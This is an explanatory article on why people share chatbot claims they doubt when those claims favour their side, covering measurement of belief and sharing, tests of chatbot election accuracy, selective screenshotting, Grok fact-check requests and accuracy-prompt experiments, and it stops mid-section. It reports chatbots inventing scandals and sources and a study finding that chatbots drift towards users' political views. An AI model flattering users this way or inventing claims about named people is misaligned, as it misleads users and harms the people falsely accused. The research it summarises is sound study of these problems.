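# Why people spread chatbot statements they suspect are false when the statements flatter their side

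## Believing, suspecting and sharing: the terms and the measures

People share political claims for many reasons besides believing them. Since AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini came into wide use, some of those claims have come from chatbots. Someone asks about a politician, the chatbot gives a false answer, and people share a screenshot of it on social media, sometimes even though they doubt it. Psychologists and political scientists have several explanations for why people share claims they suspect are false when the claims flatter their side, based mostly on experiments with news headlines. No known experiment has examined how partisans decide whether to share a chatbot's claim that they doubt.

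In an invented example, Dana votes for one party and dislikes the other. She sees a screenshot in which a chatbot states that a senator from the other party took a $40,000 bribe from a building firm. She has heard nothing like this before, and she knows that chatbots make things up. She would put the odds that the claim is true at about one in five, but she posts the screenshot anyway.

The screenshot shows a chatbot statement, which is a claim that an AI chatbot produced and that people pass on as something the chatbot said, in a screenshot, quotation, link or public reply. For Dana it is also a congruent statement, meaning that it favours her side or damages the other, whether or not it is true.

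Belief here means how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, so it comes in degrees. Dana's belief in the claim she posts is low. Her suspicion is active because she has the doubt in mind as she posts. Suspicion is latent when a person would report a doubt if asked but isn't thinking about it when she shares. Dana's would have been latent if she had scrolled, laughed and shared the post within three seconds, even though she would have said "probably not true" if a friend had stopped her to ask. The post would look the same in both cases, but a reminder to think about accuracy might stop her only in the hurried one, because in the other she has already considered it.

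People may also have no doubts about a statement until someone asks. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) left open whether people who are not thinking about accuracy hold no belief either way or assume by default that what they read is true. In either case, asking about accuracy would produce some of the suspicion that a survey records.

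Three descriptions of a share are easy to confuse. "Shared although false" describes only the claim, so it also fits a share by Dana's uncle, who believes every word about the senator. "Shared although doubted" describes the sharer's state of mind, and it would still fit Dana if prosecutors charged the senator next month and proved the chatbot right. "Shared in order to deceive" describes the sharer's aim, which is to make other people believe something the sharer thinks is untrue. Dana may instead want to annoy the senator's supporters, or to see whether anybody can confirm the story.

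The standard terms have no word for someone who shares a claim while doubting it. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) defines misinformation as false information that people spread, intentionally or not, and disinformation as the kind they spread intentionally. Dana intends to post, but it is hard to say whether she intends to post a falsehood. *No one is immune to misinformation* (Saling, Mallal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between sharing a falsehood that one believes, one that one is unsure about, and one that one believes to be false. In its survey of 1,397 Australian readers of a fact-checking newsletter about COVID-19, 24 percent said they had shared information without knowing whether it was true. Of those 339 people, 38 percent did so mainly to get a second opinion, 36 percent because they found the information interesting, and 7 percent to support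 a cause. These readers were mostly over 50 and had signed up to read fact-checks, so the proportions may not apply to partisans sharing chatbot screenshots. The results do show that sharing in doubt is common among people who have no wish to deceive anyone.

### How experiments measure belief and sharing

Platform records show what people posted but not what they thought of it, so researchers ask people directly. In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 real news items, each with a headline, picture and opening sentence. Half the items were true and half false; half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two yes-or-no questions. One group was asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, the claim in the headline was accurate, and the other whether they would "consider sharing this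 story online".

The second question measures sharing intention, and people can state an intention in a survey without risking a quarrel with a relative. In defence of the measure, Pennycook and colleagues point to evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also shared more on real platforms. That evidence compares headlines, so it doesn't show whether a particular person does what she says she would do.

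Asking the same people whether a statement is accurate and whether they would share it is a problem because each question affects the answer to the other. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3,157 Americans in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*. People who were first asked whether they would share a headline were 35 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones, according to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*. When the sharing question came straight after each accuracy judgement, they were 18 percent worse. Epstein told MIT News that the accuracy question also has an effect: "The second you ask people about accuracy, you're prompting them."

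When the accuracy and sharing questions go to different participants, no one answers both, so researchers have to compare groups. For example, one group might rate the accuracy of a set of congruent chatbot statements, while a second, similar group says which of them it would share.

| Congruent statements | Rate as accurate | Would share | Belief–sharing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
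| False | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The belief–sharing gap is the percentage of people who would share an item minus the percentage who judge it accurate. For the false statements, that is 35 − 20 = 15 points. Sharing discernment is the percentage who would share true items minus the percentage who would share false ones, here 45 − 35 = 10 points. The same subtraction in the accuracy column gives 70 − 20 = 50 points, so these imaginary people can tell true from false much better than their sharing suggests. Pennycook and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment, where a headline's truth had a large effect on how often one group rated it accurate and a much smaller effect on how often the other group would share it. Sharing discernment in real experiments can be even smaller. In the pooled experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, it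 was 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five points in a hundred, among participants who had received no reminder about accuracy.

Neither number identifies people like Dana. If the two groups are alike, a gap of 15 points means that at least 15 people in 100 would share a false statement without rating it accurate. The figure could be as high as 35 if none of the 20 who believe the statement would share it. Discernment doesn't measure how much a group shares. A group willing to share 15 percent of true statements and 5 percent of false ones also scores 10 points, but it would spread a seventh as much falsehood as the group in the table.

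Some researchers accept the disturbance so that they can link each person's doubts to that person's sharing choices. In *Everyday non-partisan fake news*, participants first said which of 42 news items they would share, then rated how likely each was to be fake on a seven-point scale. But before the ratings, the researchers told participants that some of the items were fake, which could easily have made them suspect items they hadn't doubted when choosing what to share.

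A yes-or-no question about accuracy loses much more information. Dana, who thinks the claim has a one in five chance of being true, answers no, and so does a reader who is certain that the chatbot invented the bribe. Someone at 55 percent counts as a believer, while someone at 45 percent, who is almost as sure, counts as a doubter. A finer scale helps only if the analysis keeps the answers separate. In a later experiment, Pennycook and colleagues offered four answers, from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", but merged them into two when estimating why people share false headlines, so anyone who chose "somewhat accurate" despite serious misgivings counted as a believer.

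Measures of belief that allow only a yes or a no misdescribe some people who share false stories. Perach et al. (2023) wrote to Twitter users who had reposted false political stories and asked whether they had thought the stories were correct at the time. Six of the 59 who took part replied that the degree of truth did not matter.

The wording of the sharing question also affects how well people appear to separate true from false. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, noticed that the usual accuracy question appeals to "the best of your knowledge" about a "claim", while the usual sharing question asks whether people would "consider" sharing a "story". They swapped the phrases in three experiments with 1,656 people in Germany and Britain. Participants separated true from false better when the sharing question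 appealed to their knowledge, but rewording the accuracy question made no difference. The gap between judging and sharing narrowed but did not close, so phrasing explains only part of it. Still, two studies that word the sharing question differently will report different amounts of discernment from the same public.

Studies that use different headlines can also find different gaps between what people believe and what they share. In *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of items can strongly affect a study's results, and recommend testing the items on a separate sample first. If an experimenter picks absurd headlines, few people will rate them accurate, and that alone can widen the gap. All of these measurements concern news items or short factual claims. The same definitions apply to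 chatbot statements, but any estimate of the gap for those statements is a guess until someone measures it.

### The chatbot as a witness

Most of what the public knows about a senator's dealings rests on testimony, which in philosophy means accepting a claim on a speaker's word. The hearer has not checked the claim and usually cannot. Trusting the speaker can still be reasonable, commonly because the speaker was in a position to know and has something to lose by lying. For example, a clerk who says she saw a bribe change hands was in the room, and she risks her reputation and perhaps her job if she made the story up.

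A chatbot is an unusual source on both counts. It has no first-hand knowledge of the senator. It generates text from patterns in its training data, and if it can search the web, it can at best relay what some person has reported. It also lacks the reputation that a neighbour or a local reporter has among the people they talk to. The company behind it has a reputation and can be sued for defamation. But a chatbot that invents a bribe in one conversation will answer the next person in the same assured tone, and that person will probably never hear about the false claim.

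Krueger and Osler argue in *AI Gossip* (2025) that such a speaker can still gossip. They define gossip as needing a speaker, a hearer and an absent third person, and its content must be juicy, meaning that it goes beyond common knowledge and typically involves someone breaking a norm. They deny that chatbots are conscious and grant that chatbots lack a human gossip's motives, but think the structural resemblance is enough. One of their examples is ChatGPT's false claim that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, which closely resembles Dana's screenshot. The screenshot does not fit their working definition perfectly, because the definition sets aside celebrity gossip, partly because public figures have complicated interests in privacy, and a senator is a public figure.

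Krueger and Osler argue that people who tell wildly implausible stories about a colleague lose credibility with listeners, but that gossip passing from one chatbot to another has no such check. Dana's post brings a person back into the chain, and her friends can think less of her for sharing it. But she also has an excuse, because she can say that she only showed what the chatbot said.

That excuse makes belief harder to measure with chatbot screenshots than with headlines. A screenshot claims both that the chatbot produced these words and that the senator took the money. Dana can be sure of the first claim and doubt the second. If a survey asks her whether the post is "accurate", she may truthfully say yes even if she thinks the senator is innocent, so the question has to ask specifically about the bribe.

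### The sharing rule

A small formula makes the rival explanations easier to compare. The sharing rule is this reference's own simplification, and nobody has fitted it to data. A person shares when

S + A × p − C > 0

S is the benefit of helping one's side, A is the benefit of passing on something true, and p is the felt probability that the statement is true. C is the guilt or embarrassment the person expects from sharing it. The units are arbitrary.

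In the base case, Dana has S = 3, A = 4, p = 0.2 and C = 4. The sum is 3 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.2, so she does not share. She would share only if p were above (C − S) / A = 0.25. The values are deliberately close to this threshold so that a modest change in any term can change her decision.

The rule is crude in three ways. It treats C as fixed, although people should expect less embarrassment from a claim the more likely they think it is to be true. It has no term for amusement or for wanting a second opinion, though both are real motives for sharing. It also assumes that Dana weighs everything at once, which some researchers deny.

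In the story, Dana did post. If the rule is roughly right, something must have differed from the base case, and the explanations disagree about what. She may not have been thinking about accuracy, in which case she considered neither C nor A × p. On the view that loyalty outweighs accuracy, S is larger than 3. People who share for the sake of a larger truth have a higher p, because they are judging the broader message that the senator's party is corrupt, not the sentence about the $40,000. C may also be lower if Dana expects people to blame the chatbot.

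## How false chatbot statements about public figures arise and circulate

Suppose a man named Leo made the screenshot Dana saw about the senator's alleged $40,000 bribe. He asked a chatbot about the senator, perhaps in words that already assumed corruption. If the answer disappointed him, he could ask again or try another chatbot. Then he cropped the answer he liked best and posted it. Dana sees only the picture, so she can't tell how much of the accusation comes from a chatbot's mistake and how much from Leo's persistence.

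### Errors and leading questions

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what people have written there, which may be very little for a minor politician. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that ChatGPT and Gemini would give voters only basic facts about him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). He published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers then connected his personal history to his policies. A rival could presumably get a similar result by posting a page of false accusations.

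NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a test of its own and cites Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A new rumour about a state senator fits that description well, at least until a reporter looks into it.

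A falsehood can also come from the user's question. If a senator never took a bribe, a chatbot asked "Why did the senator take the bribe?" can go wrong simply by answering. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked six chatbots questions with false premises. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It warned that official confirmation was missing only in the sixth paragraph, so a screenshot of the opening would leave the warning out.

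### How often chatbots get political questions wrong

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Several groups tested the reliability of chatbot answers in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI questioned four chatbots about the news. For *Electoral Hallucinations*, the British think tank Demos tested five services before Scotland's May election. The Dewey Square Group checked answers about how to vote in the American midterms, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results.

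| Test | Date | Services | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 27 March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok, Replika | 75 per service, on three Scottish constituencies | 34.1% of answers had factual errors |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Law | Published 20 May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | More than 3,100 on all news topics | Nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error |
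| NPR and NewsGuard | Mid-July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 30, on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter of answers failed or were muddled |
| Dewey Square, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Voting logistics | 13.9% of answers outdated or inaccurate |

The Demos test comes closest to Dana's screenshot. Local Government Lawyer reported that its errors included an invented candidate, an invented expenses scandal and an invented nepotism scandal, along with less dramatic mistakes such as a wrong date for election day. About a third of the answers contained some error. Robinson reports in *A Scottish Post* that each service was asked 75 questions, which makes 375 answers in all. If those two scandals were the only ones, perhaps one answer in 190 contained the kind of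 error that Leo could use.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact recorded mistakes chatbots make about named people. From February 2026, its reporters put neutrally worded questions to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, just before publishing fact-checks on the same claims. They logged 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact didn't say how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false account of the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, falsely attributed a remark about Britain to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. When the reporters asked again after publishing their fact-check, Grok dropped the false quotation but denied that Mamdani was mayor.

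Much of the difference between these figures comes from what the testers counted as an error. Forum AI failed an answer for a single factual error, while NPR looked only at the gist and the central facts. The subjects also differed in difficulty. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 foreign falsehoods in the NPR test, but few people write about the candidates in a single Scottish constituency. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own corrections were online, when the chatbots had the least material to draw on. Demos included Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would choose for election research. Error rates also varied widely by product. On the midterm voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

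OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection, which does not reproduce what ordinary users see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it tried them again. OpenAI and Anthropic also contested parts of the findings about the midterms. The companies have released newer models since these tests, so the percentages may not apply to the chatbot Leo would open today. Screenshots of old errors still circulate after a company fixes the errors.

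### Answers fitted to the person asking

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning their answers drift towards what the user seems to believe. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) examined whether ChatGPT and Grok give people with different politics different accounts of the same facts. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political identities, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. They ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

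In every run, the simulated user tried to win the chatbot over by arguing about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without naming its ideology. It ended each conversation with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. The researchers then asked the chatbot six factual questions in the same session, using the same wording in every run.

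*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's opening view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to different personas. Their factual answers changed much less. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT answered with a plain no in more than 85 percent of sessions with liberal and centrist personas, but in only about 60 to 70 percent with the most conservative one. Grok's figure fell from about 75 percent for liberals to 65 percent for the most conservative persona. The remaining answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers hardly varied with the persona's politics on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

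If Leo has spent ten minutes complaining about the senator's party, the chatbot might therefore give him a softer denial than it would give Dana, and a sentence about "allegations" looks damaging in a screenshot that leaves out the rest. Softening a denial is still very different from inventing a bribe. None of the six questions concerned a politician's conduct, so the audit doesn't show whether chatbots make up scandals to please partisans.

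Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because their simulated users signalled their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also looked for the effect in 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the wording on each side from −1, for terms that liberals favour (such as "undocumented worker"), to +1, for terms that conservatives favour (such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score rose by one point, ChatGPT's rose by about 0.32. These users were unusual in that they had sought out a free public version of the chatbot and agreed to have their conversations recorded, but the result still suggests that a few loaded words can be enough to slant an answer.

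The same tendency makes a chatbot's own politics harder to measure. Researchers usually use fixed questionnaires, which tend to place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that such results partly reflect models adapting to the kind of person who appears to be giving the test.

### Choosing which answer to keep

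Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and Leo decides which one other people see. Suppose the senator is innocent and the chatbot makes the false accusation in 5 percent of attempts. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that all 20 attempts avoid the accusation is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so

P(at least one false accusation in 20 attempts) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

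If a chatbot answers incorrectly 5 percent of the time, Leo has about a 64 percent chance of getting his screenshot within 20 attempts, and he reaches even odds after 14. If a leading question raised the error rate to 15 percent, he would reach even odds after five. The Demos test suggests a rate of 0.5 percent for invented scandals, which would give him about a 10 percent chance within 20 attempts.

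This selection also weakens the screenshot as evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the senator took a bribe, and that the chatbot would make the accusation in 60 percent of attempts if it were true and 5 percent if it were false. If Leo asked once and posted whatever came back, the accusation should raise the viewer's estimate to

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%

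If Leo asked up to 20 times and would have posted any accusation he got, he would almost certainly have a screenshot to post if the senator were guilty, and would have one 64 percent of the time if the senator were innocent. The estimate should then rise only to

(0.05 × 1.00) / (0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.64) ≈ 8%

The two screenshots would be identical. A viewer who doesn't know how many times Leo asked can't tell which calculation applies.

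This can also happen without anyone cheating, if twenty people each ask once out of curiosity. Anyone who gets the accusation posts it, and the rest have nothing worth posting. The chance that a false screenshot appears is the same 64 percent, and with a thousand people asking, it is close to certain.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Leo will succeed on his first attempt if the error comes from a false web page that the chatbot finds every time, and retrying won't help him if the model reliably rejects the accusation. Repetition helps him most when the model's answers vary. How often people retry before posting a chatbot's answer is unknown, because the discarded answers stay in private conversations.

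### Asking a chatbot in front of an audience

On X, people can question the chatbot Grok in public by tagging it beneath someone's post. Grok answers in the same thread, usually within minutes, and anyone can read both the question and the reply. This gives researchers a record that they don't have for private conversations.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to check a post on X, made between February and September 2025. (Other versions of the paper give somewhat lower totals.) The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own account on X, and made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. According to Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in the six months after its integration into X.

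Users who sent fact-checking requests to Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, so a partisan who consulted both could choose the verdict about one time in seven. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a smaller difference in a newer version of the comparison, which used 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another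 59.3 percent of the time. Because professionals disagree so often on these posts, a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence that the bot was wrong.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written the check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. The experiment measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether knowing the bot's name also changes what people share.

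People tag chatbots to debate and joke as well as to get information. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and used a language model to classify what each user wanted. Requests for information made up 36.6 percent and requests to verify a claim 17.8 percent. Another 12.5 percent were attempts to debate, which include looking for supporting arguments, and 9.9 percent were jokes. About three-quarters of users asked only once. Debate made up 10.3 percent of their prompts, compared with 18.6 percent of prompts from users who came back.

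A request to verify a post may be a jab at the person who wrote it. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 posts from early 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to check a fact. A language model classed 24.4 percent of them as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives a reader who doubts the answer little to check.

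Few people see most of these exchanges. In the *Asking Grok* sample, the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. But the median doesn't show how many views the few most popular replies got, and the count covers only Grok's own post, not screenshots of it that someone might share with a large following.

People seem much less interested in information when they call on Grok beneath politicians' posts. Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026), in *'Grok, is this true?'*, read 525 replies that called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders in the ten weeks before the May 2025 election. They judged that 12.8 percent were attempts to learn something. Another 15.8 percent attacked a politician's morals, and 14.9 percent used ideological stereotypes. One user asked Grok to name the most dishonest politician in Portugal and to give only the name.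 Only five of the 525 replies had a positive tone, so these users were calling on Grok mostly to damage somebody's reputation.

Paisana and colleagues describe "argumentation by proxy", in which a user words a prompt so that Grok will produce an insult or accusation, apparently to avoid being held responsible for it. They also noticed people asking repeatedly about divisive subjects such as rent ceilings, seemingly to get an answer that confirmed what they already thought. This repeated asking is the closest behavior in these studies to Leo's 20 attempts, although the researchers did not measure how often it happened or whether it worked.

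In the Portuguese study, coders couldn't determine the tone of 47.2 percent of the replies, the largest group. A typical one asks which company owns the newspaper that a party leader writes for, which could be an honest question or an insinuation. The researchers classed all of these replies as innuendo, which may overstate how many people had already made up their minds. They studied only what people asked Grok, so the results don't show how many of these prompts produced a false statement.

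### The National Guard photographs

In June 2025 President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of soldiers sleeping on bare floors. The photographs were genuine, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published them, but some people suspected they were old or fake and asked chatbots about them. WIRED reported that month that Grok placed the photographs in Afghanistan in 2021 and that ChatGPT identified one as a picture of Kabul airport. Users then posted the wrong answers as proof that Newsom was spreading fakes.

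These statements favored Newsom's opponents. They also looked like fact-checks, so people who posted them could appear to be correcting a falsehood while spreading one. Paisana and colleagues describe an Al Jazeera analysis of people who called on Grok under Newsom's posts about the protests and under a post by Elon Musk about Trump. It found that most wanted context or a fact-check, though trolling was also common.

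Like other platform records, these posts don't show whether the people accusing Newsom believed the answers. Neither would a complete log of their prompts. If Leo asked the same question 20 times and posted the last answer, he may have distrusted the first 19 and believed the last, or he may have posted the last one despite distrusting it.

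## The view that people share without thinking about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues think that many people who share falsehoods neither believe nor distrust them, because they aren't thinking about truth when they share. In their view, people care about accuracy and are fairly good at judging it, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to. The typical sharer is like Dana, who is in a hurry and would suspect the statement only after stopping to consider whether it was true.

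Pennycook and colleagues call this view the inattention account and test it against two others. According to the confusion account, people share falsehoods because they believe them, while in the preference account they share claims they think are false because they care more about something else, such as politics. The experiments all used news headlines or links to news sites, so applying the results to chatbot statements is an inference.

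### Judging headlines and sharing them

In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked one group whether each of 36 headlines was accurate and another group whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows how much a headline's truth and its politics changed the percentage of people who answered yes.

| Difference between headlines | "Is it accurate?" | "Would you share it?" |
|---|---|---|
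| True rather than false | +55.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Suits the participant's party rather than the other | +10.1 points | +19.3 points |

People gave less weight to truth, and more to party, when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. Participants asked about sharing would consider sharing 37.4 percent of the false headlines that suited their side, while those asked about accuracy rated only 18.2 percent of such headlines accurate, a gap of about 19 points. The gap was wider for the false headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests", which only 15.7 percent of Republicans rated accurate but 51.1 percent would consider sharing.

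Confusion can't explain that much sharing, but a preference for party over accuracy can, since people with that preference would answer this way. Pennycook and colleagues counter that participants most often called it "extremely important" to share only accurate news. In a separate survey, 401 Americans rated accuracy as more important than whether a post was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. These answers are weak evidence, because someone who routinely posts doubtful stories about the other party could say the same.

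Results from Germany are harder to explain by party loyalty. Bell and Buchner used statements about medicine, science and the environment, such as "Noise increases the risk of heart attack". Their participants also distinguished true statements from false ones much better when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. A few topics, such as vaccines and wind turbines, are politically charged, but most gave people no side to support.

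### A reminder before sharing

The inattention and preference accounts predict different effects from a reminder about accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to judge the accuracy of a nonpolitical headline, telling them it was a pretest for another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share various political headlines on Facebook. The accuracy prompt gave people no information about the political headlines and no new reason to care about truth. If people already knew they were sharing false headlines and didn't mind, the prompt should have changed nothing.

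In two experiments, with 727 and 780 participants, the accuracy prompt lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by 0.055 and 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had no detectable effect on their willingness to share true ones. Sharing discernment roughly doubled, and it improved more for headlines that suited the participants' own side than for those that suited the other side. A third experiment used a sample that resembled the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. Some participants rated how funny the first headline was instead of how accurate, and rating humor had no effect. Without the accuracy prompt, participants barely distinguished true from false headlines in what they would share, with a discernment of about 0.02, and the prompt raised this to 0.07.

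Two further results suggest that the prompt worked by changing what people were thinking about. The prompt reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had found least plausible. It also didn't change how important participants said accuracy was, so it doesn't seem to have altered their values.

However, people remained mostly as willing to share false headlines after the prompt. It reduced their willingness by a little under a fifth in the first two experiments, and by 10 percent in the later experiments pooled in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*. Defenders of the inattention account can reply that one question about an unrelated headline is a weak reminder, which many people will have forgotten a few headlines later. An equally simple explanation, from the preference account, is that the people who kept sharing didn't mind that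 the headlines were false.

Pennycook and colleagues also tried the prompt on Twitter. They chose 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy. The researchers followed these users from accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and, after being followed back, sent them a private message asking how accurate a non-political headline was. They picked the day of each message at random so they could compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one.

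They scored each shared link from 0 to 1 by how much fact-checkers trusted the site. Breitbart scored 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and The New York Times 0.93. The users' average before the message was 0.34. In the 24 hours after it, average quality rose by 4.8 percent and total quality, summed over all of a user's links, rose by 9.0 percent. Those figures exclude days on which a user would have shared no rated links even without the message; with those days included, the increases were 2.1 and 4.0 percent. A rise of 4.8 percent takes the average from 0.34 to about 0.36, still below Fox News. Discernment, measured as the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to fake or hyperpartisan ones, was 2.8 times higher after the message, an increase of only about 0.06 links per user per day.

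This experiment recorded what people posted, which the surveys could not do. But the researchers scored websites rather than individual stories, and they didn't ask users what they believed. They also found that none of the analyses they had registered in advance was valid, because users who shared nothing on a given day had no quality score. They ran 192 alternative analyses instead, and 82 percent of those showed a significant improvement.

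The message improved the links that people reposted without comment, but it made no detectable difference when they wrote their own post or added a remark. That fits the inattention account, since someone who stops to write has more time to think about accuracy. It also suggests that a reminder could stop Dana from reposting a screenshot with one tap but would do little to stop Leo, who questioned the chatbot, cropped its answer and wrote a caption.

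### The limited-attention model

The paper's supplement presents a mathematical model of attention. Each post has three features, scored from 0 to 1: how false it seems, how well it suits the reader's politics and how funny it is. The reader weights each feature by how much she cares about it. Falseness counts against sharing, and the other two count in favour. But she can consider only two of the three features in any one decision. In the simplest version, she shares the post if the weighted scores of those two add up to more than zero.

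Suppose a post is plainly false, perfectly suited to Dana's politics and very funny, so it scores 1 on every feature. Dana gives accuracy a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 0.3. The table compares the case where she cares slightly less about politics than about accuracy with the case where she cares slightly more.

| What she considers | Politics weight 0.8 | Politics weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
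| Accuracy and politics | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, doesn't share | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, shares |
| Accuracy and humour | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, doesn't share | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, doesn't share |
| Politics and humour | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, shares | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, shares |

Suppose a person considers accuracy 40 percent of the time, pairing it equally often with politics and with humour. If she gives politics a weight of 0.8, she shares only when she overlooks accuracy, which is 60 percent of the time. A prompt that made her consider accuracy half the time would lower her sharing rate to 50 percent.

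With a politics weight of 1.2, Dana cares more about her side than about the truth, but the prompt still lowers her sharing from 80 to 75 percent, because thinking about accuracy sometimes stops her from thinking about politics. A drop in sharing after a prompt therefore doesn't prove that people put accuracy above party. In this model, a prompt is certain to fail only if accuracy matters less to the reader than both politics and humour.

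Pennycook and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the model to two of the prompt experiments to estimate the weights people actually have. They fixed the weight on accuracy at 1 and looked for the other values that best reproduced how willing Democrats and Republicans were to share each headline, with and without a prompt. The best estimate of the weight on politics was below 1 in one experiment and not reliably different from 1 in the other. Without a prompt, participants considered accuracy an estimated 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 60 percent in the other. The model's predictions matched the observed sharing well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80.

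The weights are better supported than the attention figures. Pennycook and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which people are more likely to notice the features they care about. It fitted the data equally well and gave the same weights, but in the first of the two experiments its estimate of the chance that people considered accuracy was 7 percent instead of 40. Data on what people share therefore can't show on their own how inattentive people are. The weights also describe an average participant, so they could hide a minority who care far more about party than truth.

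When Dana doesn't think about accuracy, A × p drops out of the sharing rule. C drops out too, assuming her guilt and embarrassment come from the thought that the claim may be false. That leaves S = 3, so she shares. If only A × p dropped out, the sum would be 3 − 4 = −1, and she would be further from sharing than in the base case. A reminder about accuracy restores both terms and returns the sum to −0.2, so she doesn't share. Someone with S = 4 would share even after a reminder, because their sum would be 0.8.

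### Dividing up the false shares

Pennycook and colleagues also estimated how much of the sharing of false headlines each account explains. They showed 24 headlines to 710 Americans. The main analysis included only the 400 or so who said they would ever share political content on Facebook. A control group said only whether they would share each headline. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, so everyone in that group had to consider accuracy.

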